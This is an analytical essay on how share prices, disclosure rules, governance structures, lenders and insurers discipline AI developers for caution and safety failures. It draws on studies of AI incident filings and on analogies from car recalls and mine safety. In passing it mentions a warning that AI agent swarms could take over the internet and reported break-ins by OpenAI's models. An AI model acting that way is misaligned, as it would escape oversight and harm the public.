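On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down for safety reasons. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, supported the idea over the weekend. On Monday, AI-linked shares fell around the world.

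These falls suggest that investors may penalize companies for caution as well as for failure. Suppose a $2 trillion developer announces a three-month delay to test a model, and its value falls by 1%, or $20 billion. If the delay is meant to prevent a failure that would cost $60 billion, and investors have not already counted the benefit of preventing it, shareholders gain only if the delay cuts the chance of failure by more than about 33 percentage points. If the market reacted this way to every delay, companies would have less reason to take the precautions that penalties for failure are supposed to encourage.

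The table's closing prices come from *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026) and the Korean market report *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향* (정, 2026). Its morning prices come from *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026).

| Shares | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.5% |
| Nvidia | −3.4% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a measure of chip shares | −5.9% |
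| SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI | −10.7% |
| Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | +1.4% to almost +2% (morning) |
| Amazon | −1.6% (morning) |
| Adobe, Intuit and Autodesk | +5.3% to +7.8% |

Companies that sell chips or had invested in OpenAI lost the most, while three of the largest chip buyers gained. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg by saying that if AI progress slows, the cloud companies can stop building data centres and profit from those they already have.

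Suppose such a company takes in $150 billion a year from its operations and spends $100 billion of it on data centres. If it cuts construction by 40%, it keeps $90 billion a year instead of $50 billion, and its suppliers lose $40 billion in orders. On this reading, investors penalized the suppliers for other companies' caution. They also rewarded Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which develop AI models themselves and so are among the companies that would have to be cautious.

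The gains seem to have lasted until the close. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reported that communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, rose 2.79%, while the technology sector fell 1.67%.

Investors do not seem to have been pricing the danger itself. Amodei had warned that within six to twelve months AI could become capable of directing a swarm of agents that takes over the internet. If investors had taken that seriously, companies that depend on the internet, including online advertisers and software firms, should have lost heavily. Instead, they were among the day's winners, and Choe notes that more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell. The software firms had lost value earlier because investors feared competition from AI, so slower AI development was good news for them.

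Investors may also have expected regulation. Under some of the weekend's proposals, governments would impose a slowdown, which would reduce chip sales just as a voluntary one would. It is hard to tell from share prices which kind investors expected. President Trump rejected the calls on Monday, and the Nasdaq index recovered more than half of its early loss that day. Falling oil prices could explain the recovery equally well.

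Several other events contributed to the losses. Altman had said that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to sell shares to the public, which delayed a large payment to SoftBank and may explain much of its fall. Oil prices had risen after an attack on a Saudi pipeline, the yield on ten-year government bonds had briefly reached 5%, and traders thought interest rates were very likely to rise that week. Shares in fast-growing companies tend to fall most when rates rise because more of their profits lie far in the future. But Alphabet and Meta faced the same interest rates as Nvidia, so rates alone cannot explain the split.

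The next day's share prices did not settle the matter. AMD, which competes with Nvidia, gained 3.48% in early trading, according to International Business Times' *AMD Shares Rebound 3.48% as Chip Stocks Recover* (2026). But 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.5% as Tech Leads Broad Market Retreat* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq closed 0.84% lower and attributed the losses to the expected rate rise.

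Investors that Monday were judging a slowdown by the whole industry, so their reaction is weak evidence of how they would treat a company that slowed down alone. The technology analyst Dan Ives argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up. A listed developer that delayed a model alone might therefore lose value on news that helped its competitors. Luria doubted that anyone would slow down, since no laboratory had announced a halt to training. If many investors agreed with him, an actual slowdown would reduce the chipmakers' value by more than that Monday's falls.

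### What companies tell investors about AI failures

Investors can penalize a failure only if they know about it. Two 2026 studies compared public records of AI incidents with listed US companies' SEC filings.

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) took 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database and kept the 307 that they could match to an American listed company. For each incident, they searched for it in the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following twelve months and recorded the most specific passage.

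| Most specific passage in the filings | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Described the incident | 4 |
| Described only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 |
| Mentioned the same kind of technology or harm in general | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

Even the general passages were often only loosely related to the event. In 84 of the 278 cases, the filings discussed both the technology and the kind of harm involved. In the rest they discussed only one of the two, so a warning about chatbots might count for a chatbot incident involving privacy even if the warning didn't cover privacy.

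The few incidents that companies disclosed had mostly affected their accounts or led to legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported charges of about $304 million after its home-buying algorithm failed, and GM reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise. Companies disclosed none of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, and none of the 57 errors by generative AI.

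Chincholikar and Chawla also checked whether companies were more likely to disclose worse incidents. Companies disclosed 2 of 42 severe incidents, 1 of 50 moderate ones and 4 of 215 limited ones. The differences were not significant (p = 0.61), but the test could reliably detect only a large difference, so severity may still affect disclosure. The study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if companies had disclosed about 13% of severe incidents, seven times the rate for limited ones.

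In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) asked more broadly whether a company involved in an incident had warned investors about that type of risk at all. They combined three public databases into a set of 9,001 incidents and collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Language models sorted the incidents and warnings into 24 types of risk, and people checked samples of the results. For 1,901 incidents, the company had filed reports both before and after the incident.

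Companies had named the type of risk, before or after the incident, in about half of these cases. The share depended heavily on who suffered. It was 67% for system failures, such as false answers, unreliable software and security weaknesses, but 2% (4 of 169 incidents) for what the study calls social system harms. These include disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable news and the concentration of power.

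In November 2024, Gemini told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet had warned of in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, but no warning in the filings covered that kind of harm.

A company that issues many warnings will match more incidents by chance. To allow for this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. By chance, companies would have warned in advance of 29% of the social system harms, but the actual figure was 1%. As companies issued more warnings, the share of all incidents without a matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but for social system harms it was still 96% after 2023.

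Together, the two studies show that companies often warn that their AI might fail, seldom report that it has, and almost never mention harms that spread across society. This pattern suggests that companies disclose risks according to the cost to themselves, as the law intends, since they have to disclose only material risks. Fraud also fits this explanation. When criminals run deepfake advertisements on a platform, the victims bear most of the loss, and filings omitted the risk in 42% of such cases.

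### Why silence in the filings does not mean a zero penalty

Neither study measured share prices, and an incident's absence from a company's filings is poor evidence of how it affected the share price. Journalists had reported the incidents before anyone added them to a database, so investors could react months before the next annual report. Alphabet's filings, for example, did not specifically describe any of its 86 incidents in Chincholikar and Chawla's sample, but its shares lost about a tenth of their value relative to the market after the Bard error.

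A loss can also be too small to disclose and still matter for deterrence. A $500 million loss is 0.025% of the value of a $2 trillion company, which its lawyers could reasonably consider immaterial, but investors could deduct the whole $500 million from the company's market value. Companies can also discuss an incident on an analyst call or in a press release, and Chincholikar and Chawla searched neither.

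A company's warnings about AI risk may change the penalty for an incident. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Jiang and colleagues which found that share prices react less to an incident when the company had disclosed the AI risk involved. Investors may have allowed for the risk in advance, in which case the share price already reflected part of the penalty before the incident. Warnings could also be more common at large, diversified companies, where any one incident matters less.

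Companies almost never warn investors about social system harms, so if share prices ignore these harms, prior warning can't be the reason. Investors would have to be unaware of the harms or expect them to cost the company nothing. Allmendinger and colleagues favour lack of cost as the explanation for the missing disclosures, because companies more often disclose discrimination and privacy risks, where the people harmed can complain or sue. But the study did not observe costs, so it can't rule out that social system harms carry some that companies failed to mention.

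Much of the AI industry falls outside this system. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company registered with the American regulator. OpenAI, which is not registered, was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

### Similar news with different publicity

Comparing AI cases can't separate the effect of the harm from the effect of the headlines, because the cases differ in too many other ways. Research on other corporate news comes closer.

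Foerderer and Schuetz (2022) found in *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions* that companies tended to announce breaches on days when other news was likely to distract investors, and that share prices fell less on those days. This supports the view that penalties follow publicity, and shows companies exploiting the effect.

But the companies chose the dates themselves, so the breaches announced on busy days may differ from the others. If companies save their worst breaches for busy days, the study understates how much distraction helps them. If only well-organized companies time their announcements this way, investors may have reacted mildly because they trusted those companies to repair the damage. Share prices may also have fallen less on the day because some investors reacted later, as Fedyk found for less prominent news on the Bloomberg terminal.

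Two studies of environmental, social and governance (ESG) news suggest different answers. *Corporate Goodness and Shareholder Wealth* (Krüger, 2015) found that share prices fell clearly after bad news about how companies treated their workers, customers, communities or the environment. Reactions were stronger when the news contained more legal or economic information. We would expect this if investors were responding to losses the firm itself will bear, since such information helps them estimate those losses.

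*Every Little Helps?* (Capelle-Blancard and Petit, 2019) examined about 33,000 pieces of ESG news about 100 large companies between 2002 and 2010. On average, negative news lowered a company's value by about 0.1%, and positive news did not raise it. Share prices responded to media stories but not to companies' press releases or statements by campaign groups.

The last result could mean that investors follow the headlines, or that they use newspapers to filter accusations. Journalists ignore many accusations by campaign groups and print those they consider important and well supported.

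An average loss of 0.1% would be $2 billion for the $2 trillion company, twice the loss needed to justify the $40 million precaution in the earlier example. But most of these news items were not about a new failure, and one scandal can produce dozens of them, so 0.1% is a poor estimate of the loss per failure.

The AI incident collections are now large enough to test directly whether worse failures cost more. If daily returns have noise of 1.5%, comparing the 42 severe incidents with the 215 limited ones in Chincholikar and Chawla's sample could detect a difference in one-day returns of about 0.5 percentage points. In the larger sample, comparing the 796 system failures with the 169 social system harms could detect a difference of about 0.25 points.

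Both figures rest on the false assumption that the incidents are independent. Five companies account for 76% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to filings, so many of the event windows would overlap or contain other news about the same company. The dates would also need correcting, since more than half of the matched incidents are dated from when the harm began rather than from the first public report.

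## How a lower share price reaches the people who decide

Managers decide how long to test a model and when to release it. A fall in the share price makes them more careful only if they lose something or learn something from it.

### Pay, dismissal and takeover

A lower share price affects executives most directly through their own shares, and the strength of the effect depends on the fraction of the company they own. A chief executive who holds $1 billion of shares in the $2 trillion company owns 0.05% of it. If a failure would cost the company $5 billion, the $40 million precaution, which cuts the yearly chance of failure by four percentage points, costs this executive $20,000 a year and saves $100,000 on average, a net gain of only $80,000. If the extra testing also made the executive ten percentage points less likely to earn a $2 million bonus for releasing on time, the expected loss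 of $200,000 would outweigh that gain. Shares also give executives little reason to take care if they can sell before the bad news comes out.

A lower share price can lead a board to dismiss the chief executive, but only if the directors have the power and the will to do so and connect the fall with the failure. They can hardly miss a fall of 35% like Equifax's, but a loss of 0.5% is hard to distinguish from ordinary daily price movements, so dismissal is mainly a threat after disasters.

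A low share price also attracts buyers who think they could run the company better. *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang, 2012) estimated that a fall in valuation from the upper to the lower quartile makes a takeover seven percentage points more likely, compared with an average probability of 6%. Earlier research had found only a weak link. Investors who expect a bid push up the price beforehand, so targets don't look cheap, and the study corrected for this.

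A takeover is a threat only if someone can afford to buy shares with enough votes to control the company. Hardly anyone could buy a $2 trillion company. An activist investor, who buys a small stake and campaigns for change, needs far less money but still has to persuade other shareholders with enough votes to influence the outcome.

### New capital, staff and information

When its share price is low, a company has to sell new investors a larger stake to raise the same cash. That matters only if it needs their money. A company that pays for its data centres out of profits can ignore the effect, and one that is buying back its own shares even gains from a low price.

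Staff who receive part of their pay in shares also lose when the price falls. An engineer with $3 million of shares loses $90,000 in a 3% fall, and may leave or ask for a raise. This channel works only if staff have other offers and blame management for the failure. Owning shares can also lead staff to oppose caution. When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at roughly $86 billion. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors brought him back. Most of the directors who had removed him left. People still dispute why the board acted, and staff had other reasons to want Altman back, but the people with money at stake opposed the board rather than pushing for more care.

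Managers can also learn from the share price. Bond, Edmans and Goldstein (2012) review research on this channel and trace the idea to Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that prices are a useful source of information. For managers to learn from it, the price must contain something they don't know, as Goldstein (2022) explains in the lecture slides *Information in Financial Markets and Its Real Effects*. A developer usually knows more about its model's flaws than any investor does, but investors may know more about how customers, courts and rivals will react. Managers who thought a failure trivial could therefore change their minds after a 5% fall in the share price.

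An earlier version of the review, *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (2011), therefore distinguishes prices that forecast a company's cash flows well from prices that help people make better decisions. If a developer announces a flaw and its shares fall by the right amount, the new price forecasts its cash flows well. But the managers knew about the flaw before the price fell, so the new price didn't help them find it.

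When managers learn from share prices, they can also discourage the trading that informs them. Suppose a hedge fund discovers a dangerous flaw in a model that a developer is about to release. It can bet against the shares and make $3 on each one if the release goes ahead. But if its selling alarms the managers, they may cancel the release, and the fund would make nothing. If the chance of cancellation is 70%, the fund's expected gain is $0.90 a share, so it won't trade if doing so costs $1 a share. Investors then have the least reason to trade on the flaws that managers would be most willing to fix. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang, in *Feedback Effects, Asymmetric Trading, and the Limits to Arbitrage*, show in a theoretical model that bad news consequently enters prices more slowly than good news.

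### Which developers have a share price

By December 2026 most of the large American developers of frontier AI (the most capable models) had listed shares or belonged to a listed company. The listed companies Alphabet (through Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all develop models. xAI is part of SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. OpenAI is still private and has delayed its expected listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

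At the older companies, AI failures have little effect on the share price because AI products bring in only part of the profit. If a chatbot accounts for 2% of the value of a $2 trillion company and a failure destroys a fifth of the chatbot's business, the company loses 0.4% of its value, or $8 billion. A developer that sold only the chatbot would lose 20%. Nobody will lose their job over a 0.4% fall, and a hired chief executive who owns 0.05% of the shares would lose $4 million, so managers have less reason to be careful than if they weighed the full $8 billion loss.

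Anthropic's listing could make the penalty easier to see, since nearly all of its sales come from its Claude models. But it is too early for an event study, because the shares had traded for only eleven days by 4 December, far too few for an estimation period.

The company also has little immediate need for new capital. It had $131 billion on hand before the offering (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) and expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private share sale (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). A lower share price would cost it little until it next sold shares. But Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion, so it will probably have to raise more from investors unless profits grow very quickly.

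### Who controls Anthropic, Meta and Alphabet

Buyers of Anthropic's shares got very little power over the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, describes two special shares that carry votes but no claim on profits. One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect a majority of the board. The other belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Suppliers and partners hold shares that normally have no vote.

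Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the warning in Anthropic's filing that public shareholders generally can't affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote". The founders' share lapses only when fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days. If a majority of the founders can't agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's.

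Founders also control Meta and Alphabet, but in a different way. The figures for those two are approximate.

| | Majority of ordinary votes | Who elects most directors | What founders must keep to stay in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders (50.1%) | The trust | Three members in the founders' company |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg (about 60%) | Zuckerberg | Enough shares with ten votes each |
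| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin (just over 50%) | Page and Brin | Enough shares with ten votes each |

Under founder control like Zuckerberg's at Meta, outside shareholders can't remove the founder or take over the company, but a fall in the share price has a very large effect on the founder's own wealth. Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta and can't sell most of that without losing control. If the company's $2 trillion market value fell by $60 billion, a one-eighth stake would lose $7.5 billion.

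Anthropic's founders could give away almost all of their shares and keep their votes. According to Lichtenberg, each owns about 240 million shares, worth $20 billion at the offer price of $83, and has pledged to give away 80% of them. A 3% fall in the share price would cost each founder about $600 million now and about $120 million after the donations. Each would then own a little under 0.3% of the company, still about five times the stake of the hired chief executive in the earlier example. They may also care about the value of the shares they have promised to charity.

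Anthropic's trust is a group outside management that can choose most of the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. Meta has no such group. The trustees lose no money when the share price falls, but they could act on a failure that harmed outsiders and left the share price untouched. Mowshowitz is skeptical about how much they will do so. He describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

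### Whether insulation helps or harms safety

Before Anthropic went public, Strauss and colleagues criticized the legal forms of Anthropic and OpenAI, arguing that they sounded civic-minded but shielded both companies from market oversight. Shareholders who dislike how a company handles a danger can normally vote against its directors, but at Anthropic they can in practice only sell, and the founders are free to ignore the resulting fall in the share price.

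Supporters of supervoting shares for founders reply that outside shareholders would often vote for less safety. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports, citing two people familiar with the plans, that the extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from shareholder pressure. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. If investors lose patience, they may find it easier to push for cuts to a testing team than to a data centre.

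Each side is right about some decisions. Suppose a three-month delay would take 1%, or $15 billion, off the value of a $1.5 trillion developer and make a serious failure ten percentage points less likely. If the failure would cost the company $45 billion and outsiders $200 billion, the delay would save shareholders $4.5 billion on average and outsiders $20 billion. Shareholders in control would reject the delay because it would cost them more than it saved them, while insulated founders could accept it. If the failure would instead cost the company $300 billion, the delay would save shareholders $30 billion on average and they would favor it, but insulated founders who badly wanted to be first could refuse.

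The evidence in earlier sections suggests that markets penalize companies little for harming third parties, so insulating a company's leaders from shareholder pressure sacrifices little discipline over those harms. It sacrifices more when customers are the victims, although they can still punish the company by leaving. Founder control is therefore easier to defend for the dangers that worry outsiders most, provided the founders really want to prevent them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects, which gives them legal room to act on those dangers. But under Delaware law only shareholders, not the outsiders the duty is supposed to protect, can sue to enforce it.

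Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests testing whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target. Voting control doesn't protect a company from its competitors. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, and as playing down how much the company would spend on safety. If that reading is right, Anthropic expected investors to dislike such spending even though they can't vote against it.

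Research on share returns can't settle the dispute. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that American technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4. The share structure may not explain the difference, because founders of the most promising companies can probably demand extra votes more easily. High returns also don't show that a company was careful.

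### What replaces a daily price at a private company

OpenAI's fundraising shows how much weaker and slower the price signal is for an unlisted company. In September 2026 OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later lowered its target to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had secured about $11 billion, according to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, a summary of Financial Times reporting. For $20 billion, investors would have received 1.4% of OpenAI at the first valuation and 1.6% at the second, so the lower valuation cost existing owners little. Raising at least $10 billion less than planned is a more serious constraint.

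Safety failures, such as the break-in by OpenAI's models that summer, were at most a small part of this. Faisal points to the company's valuation and its need for cash, and adds that investors became more cautious after Anthropic listed at $1.5 trillion rather than the $2 trillion first expected. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) also mentions doubts about whether data centres would earn enough. The price in a funding round reflects months of news, so nobody can work out how much any single failure cost.

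Large private investors have some advantages over public shareholders. They can ask to see test results before they commit money, and can demand a board seat or a veto as a condition of investing. This works when the developer needs the investors more than they need the developer, which was less true when investors were competing to get into every funding round.

Between funding rounds, employees and early investors sometimes sell existing shares in secondary sales. These sales produce a price more often than rounds do, but it is based on few trades, and the company can usually restrict who buys. Before Anthropic's listing, prediction markets, where people bet on future events, also gave some indication of its value. Mowshowitz estimates from them that the company's expected value fell about 4% when it reported slower growth in the third quarter.

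A listed backer's daily share price reflects its whole business, not just its stake in an AI developer. The investor guide *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that Amazon raised the stated value of its Anthropic shares by $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, so a developer's value can matter even to a very large backer. Still, if a $3 trillion company such as Microsoft owned a quarter of a $1.25 trillion developer, a 5% fall in the developer's value would reduce the value of its stake by $16 billion, or 0.5% of Microsoft's own value. SoftBank is smaller and more exposed to OpenAI, so its shares are a better indicator, though they also respond to OpenAI's listing plans and to SoftBank's other holdings. A backer's loss also puts pressure on the developer only if the backer has enough influence over it.

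Some backers have reasons to prefer that a company move quickly. Anthropic (2026) announced that seven of its suppliers and partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought $26 billion of its shares alongside the public offering. Zinner notes that one of the seven, the chipmaker Broadcom, sells Anthropic computing equipment, offers to lend it money for some of the payments and now owns about $1 billion of its shares. A 3% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Broadcom $30 million. If Broadcom sold Anthropic $20 billion of equipment at a 50% margin, a slowdown that cut orders by a tenth would cost it $1 billion in profit.

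Private companies also reveal less. American law once required a company with 500 shareholders on its books to publish regular reports. Strauss and colleagues explain that a 2012 law raised the threshold to 2,000, excluded employees who received shares as pay, and let a fund that pools money from many investors count as one shareholder. OpenAI can therefore raise billions without filing reports that might alert outsiders to a failure.

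### Lenders and insurers

Unlike shareholders, lenders earn a fixed rate of interest however well the developer does, and lose money only if it can't repay. They should therefore ignore a chatbot's embarrassing mistakes but worry about a disaster that could bankrupt the developer.

The extra interest that a company pays compared with a safe borrower is its credit spread. Ignoring any extra reward for risk, a lender that expects to recover 40% after a default needs

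spread = yearly chance of default × 60%.

If a failure raises the yearly chance of default by 0.17 percentage points, the spread on the company's new debt rises by 0.1 points. On $50 billion of new debt, that adds $50 million a year in interest, which is more than the precaution's total cost of $40 million. The interest on existing fixed-rate debt doesn't change, so this channel works only if the company borrows regularly.

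Credit rating agencies, which grade the risk of default, have reacted to failures in computer systems. In May 2019 Moody's lowered its outlook for Equifax to negative, citing the costs of the 2017 data breach. In AI, though, lenders have so far worried more about spending than about safety failures. The price of insuring against a default by the software company Oracle rose sharply in late 2025 as it borrowed to build data centres, without any safety failure. The largest technology companies earn so much that even a very costly AI failure would barely threaten their ability to repay their debts.

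Insurers could discipline firms more precisely by charging careless ones higher premiums, but many have instead tried to avoid covering AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several American insurers, including W.R. Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for the industry, began offering insurers optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

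An insurance exclusion leaves the loss with the company that uses or makes the AI, which can encourage care. A bank that expects to lose $2 million a year to its chatbot's mistakes has little reason to pay more for a better model if an insurer covers those losses at a flat premium. Once its policy excludes them, the bank should pay up to $1 million a year extra for a model that makes half as many costly mistakes. But it then gets no help from an insurer in judging which model that is.

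Anthropic warns in its S-1 filing that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Without that cover, managers would see no premium that puts a price on the risk, and the company itself couldn't pay for harm above a certain size.

### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, was never publicly listed, but it lost almost all of its value. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. Families then sued it over the deaths of underage users, and Strauss and colleagues note that in May 2025 a court allowed one such case, about a teenager's suicide, to proceed. Futurism reported in October 2026 that the company had declared bankruptcy (*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).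 In December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

The lawsuits were probably one of several causes of the low auction price. In August 2024 Google hired both of Character.AI's founders and part of its research staff, and paid a reported $2.7 billion, largely for a licence to the company's technology. Character.AI then had to compete with much larger chatbot companies without the people who had built its models. In November 2025 it stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters, and lost some of its keenest users as a result. The price may also be low because 42 state attorneys general objected to a transfer of users' chats as part of the sale, as TechSpot reported in November 2026.

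The timing of the Google deal weakens this case as an example of investors disciplining a firm. The deal reportedly paid early investors at a $2.5 billion valuation, two months before the first lawsuit over a death. The investors best placed to demand more care in 2023 had therefore sold at a profit before the losses came.

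## What firms did after losing value

A market penalty protects the public only if the company then changes how it works. Most of the evidence on whether companies do this comes from cars, mines and factories, where authorities have counted defects and injuries for decades. It is harder to establish why a company changed, because an accident that lowers the share price usually also brings an investigation, lawsuits and angry customers, and shows engineers what went wrong. Any of these could make the next product safer even if the share price had not fallen.

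### Carmakers after recalls

In *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert followed 27 car brands sold in the United States from 1995 to 2011. For each year, they divided the number of cars a brand recalled by its sales the previous year. When this ratio rose, owners of the brand's new cars reported fewer defects a year later. The year after that, vehicle faults injured fewer people and the brand had fewer recalls.

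The reduction in injuries was small. The average brand had about 70 injuries from vehicle faults per million cars sold, and recalling an additional year's worth of sales was associated with 0.9 fewer injuries per million, a 1.3% reduction. The paper's example of a drop of about 4 to 7 injuries per million assumes that recalls rise by four years' worth of sales.

Some of the reduction would happen without any change at the company, because a recall repairs dangerous cars already on the road. The fall in defects is better evidence of learning, since it covered all of the brand's new models, including those outside the recall. Chance could also explain some of the improvement, because a more ordinary year tends to follow an unusually bad one. The researchers controlled for each brand's recent record, which limits this problem but may not remove it.

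The analysis does not include share prices, so it can't separate their influence from that of the regulator, repair costs or the engineers' own discoveries. Brands that consumers rated highly improved less after large recalls, although in Klein and Leffler's theory they had the most to lose. This suggests that fear of losing a good reputation was not the main motive. Kalaignanam and colleagues suggest that a good reputation protects a brand from customers' anger and so gives it less reason to improve.

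*The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (Haunschild and Rhee, 2004) examined the regulator's influence more directly by comparing voluntary recalls with involuntary ones. It covered all recalls between 1966 and 1999 by carmakers that sold passenger cars in the United States. Companies learned more from voluntary recalls, meaning that they later had fewer involuntary ones, partly because involuntary recalls led to shallower learning.

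But a carmaker can also reduce its involuntary recalls without building better cars, by recalling them voluntarily just before the regulator acts. *Essays on Product Recall Decision and Effect* (Singh, 2021) found that carmakers recall cars in anticipation of the regulator, and that lobbying was associated with fewer voluntary recalls. *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (Astvansh, Wang and Wei, 2022) found that news coverage influenced voluntary recalls for severe defects but had no effect on involuntary recalls.

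Fear of a market penalty can also make people less safe. The University of Notre Dame's *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* describes research on 3,117 car recalls from 1966 to 2013. One company's recall tended to set off a cluster of recalls by competitors, which had delayed their own to avoid going first. Drivers kept using defective cars during the delay. AI developers have the same reason to wait for a rival to go first. Their disclosures of model break-ins in the summer of 2026 also came close together, though the first may have prompted the others to check their records.

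### Mine safety in financial reports

The best-designed study concerns American mines. After an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia in April 2010, Congress required listed mine owners to disclose safety violations in their annual and quarterly reports. Owners also had to announce within four business days any order to withdraw miners from imminent danger. The mine regulator had published the same information on its website since 2000, so the law mainly changed who was likely to see it.

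*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared 2,168 mines belonging to listed companies with 8,321 other mines. After the law took effect, safety citations fell by 11% and serious injuries by 13% at the listed companies' mines relative to the others. Serious injuries were those that killed or permanently disabled a worker or led to at least a week's absence. The 13% fall amounts to roughly one fewer serious injury a year for every 500 full-time workers.

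Public anger about the explosion is an unlikely explanation. The two groups of mines had followed similar trends for a decade, and they did not diverge after a 2006 safety law that also came after mining deaths but applied to every mine. Minor citations fell as well, which suggests that inspectors were not recording severe violations as minor ones to spare listed companies embarrassment.

Alongside this improvement, coal mines belonging to listed companies produced 7.1% less per hour of work relative to the others, which raised their labour costs by an estimated 0.9% of revenue.

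Christensen and colleagues also found that a company's shares fell by an average of 0.41% over two days when it announced an imminent danger order, and by 2.02% if the announcement was its first. Before the law, when these orders appeared only on the regulator's website, share prices barely moved. The difference is only weakly statistically significant, but it fits the view that investors respond to publicity.

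The share price losses look too small to explain the improvement. Listed owners made an average of 1.35 of these announcements in four years. If each one cut its value by 0.41%, a mining company worth $10 billion would expect to lose about $14 million a year. With yearly sales of $5 billion, the same company would spend an extra $45 million a year on labour (0.9% of sales) because of the lower productivity. A manager guided only by the share price losses would not have accepted that cost. Christensen and colleagues call the stock market one possible channel and say they could not assess others, such as managers' concern for their own reputations.

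Listed AI companies rarely describe incidents in their filings, so a similar rule for AI would add much more to what investors read there.

### Earnings targets and injuries

Investors penalize disappointing profits as well as accidents. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel write in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) that eBay's shares fell 22% when the company missed analysts' forecast for the fourth quarter of 2004 by one cent a share. They asked whether companies under pressure to meet such forecasts neglect their workers' safety.

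Companies that met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts had about 12% more injuries than other companies. About one worker in 24 was injured each year, compared with one in 27 at other companies, according to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*.

Companies that narrowly reached their targets had more injuries when they cut discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision, and when each worker produced more. A rush of orders does not seem to explain both the profits and the injuries, because companies that comfortably beat their forecasts should then have had many injuries too, and they were in the group with fewer.

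The link between pressure for profit and injuries was weaker in highly unionized industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Pressure for profit therefore did less harm where employers bore more of the cost of an injury.

Stock analysts can also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that companies followed by more analysts had lower injury rates, and their managers were more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. This is compatible with the previous finding, because analysts may watch a company's safety record throughout the year and still set a profit target that tempts managers to cut corners on safety just before the quarter ends.

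A listed AI developer faces the same temptation, because postponing a release from September to October moves the sales into the next quarter. A share-price fall like eBay's would be several times larger than any reasonable estimate of the average penalty for an AI failure.

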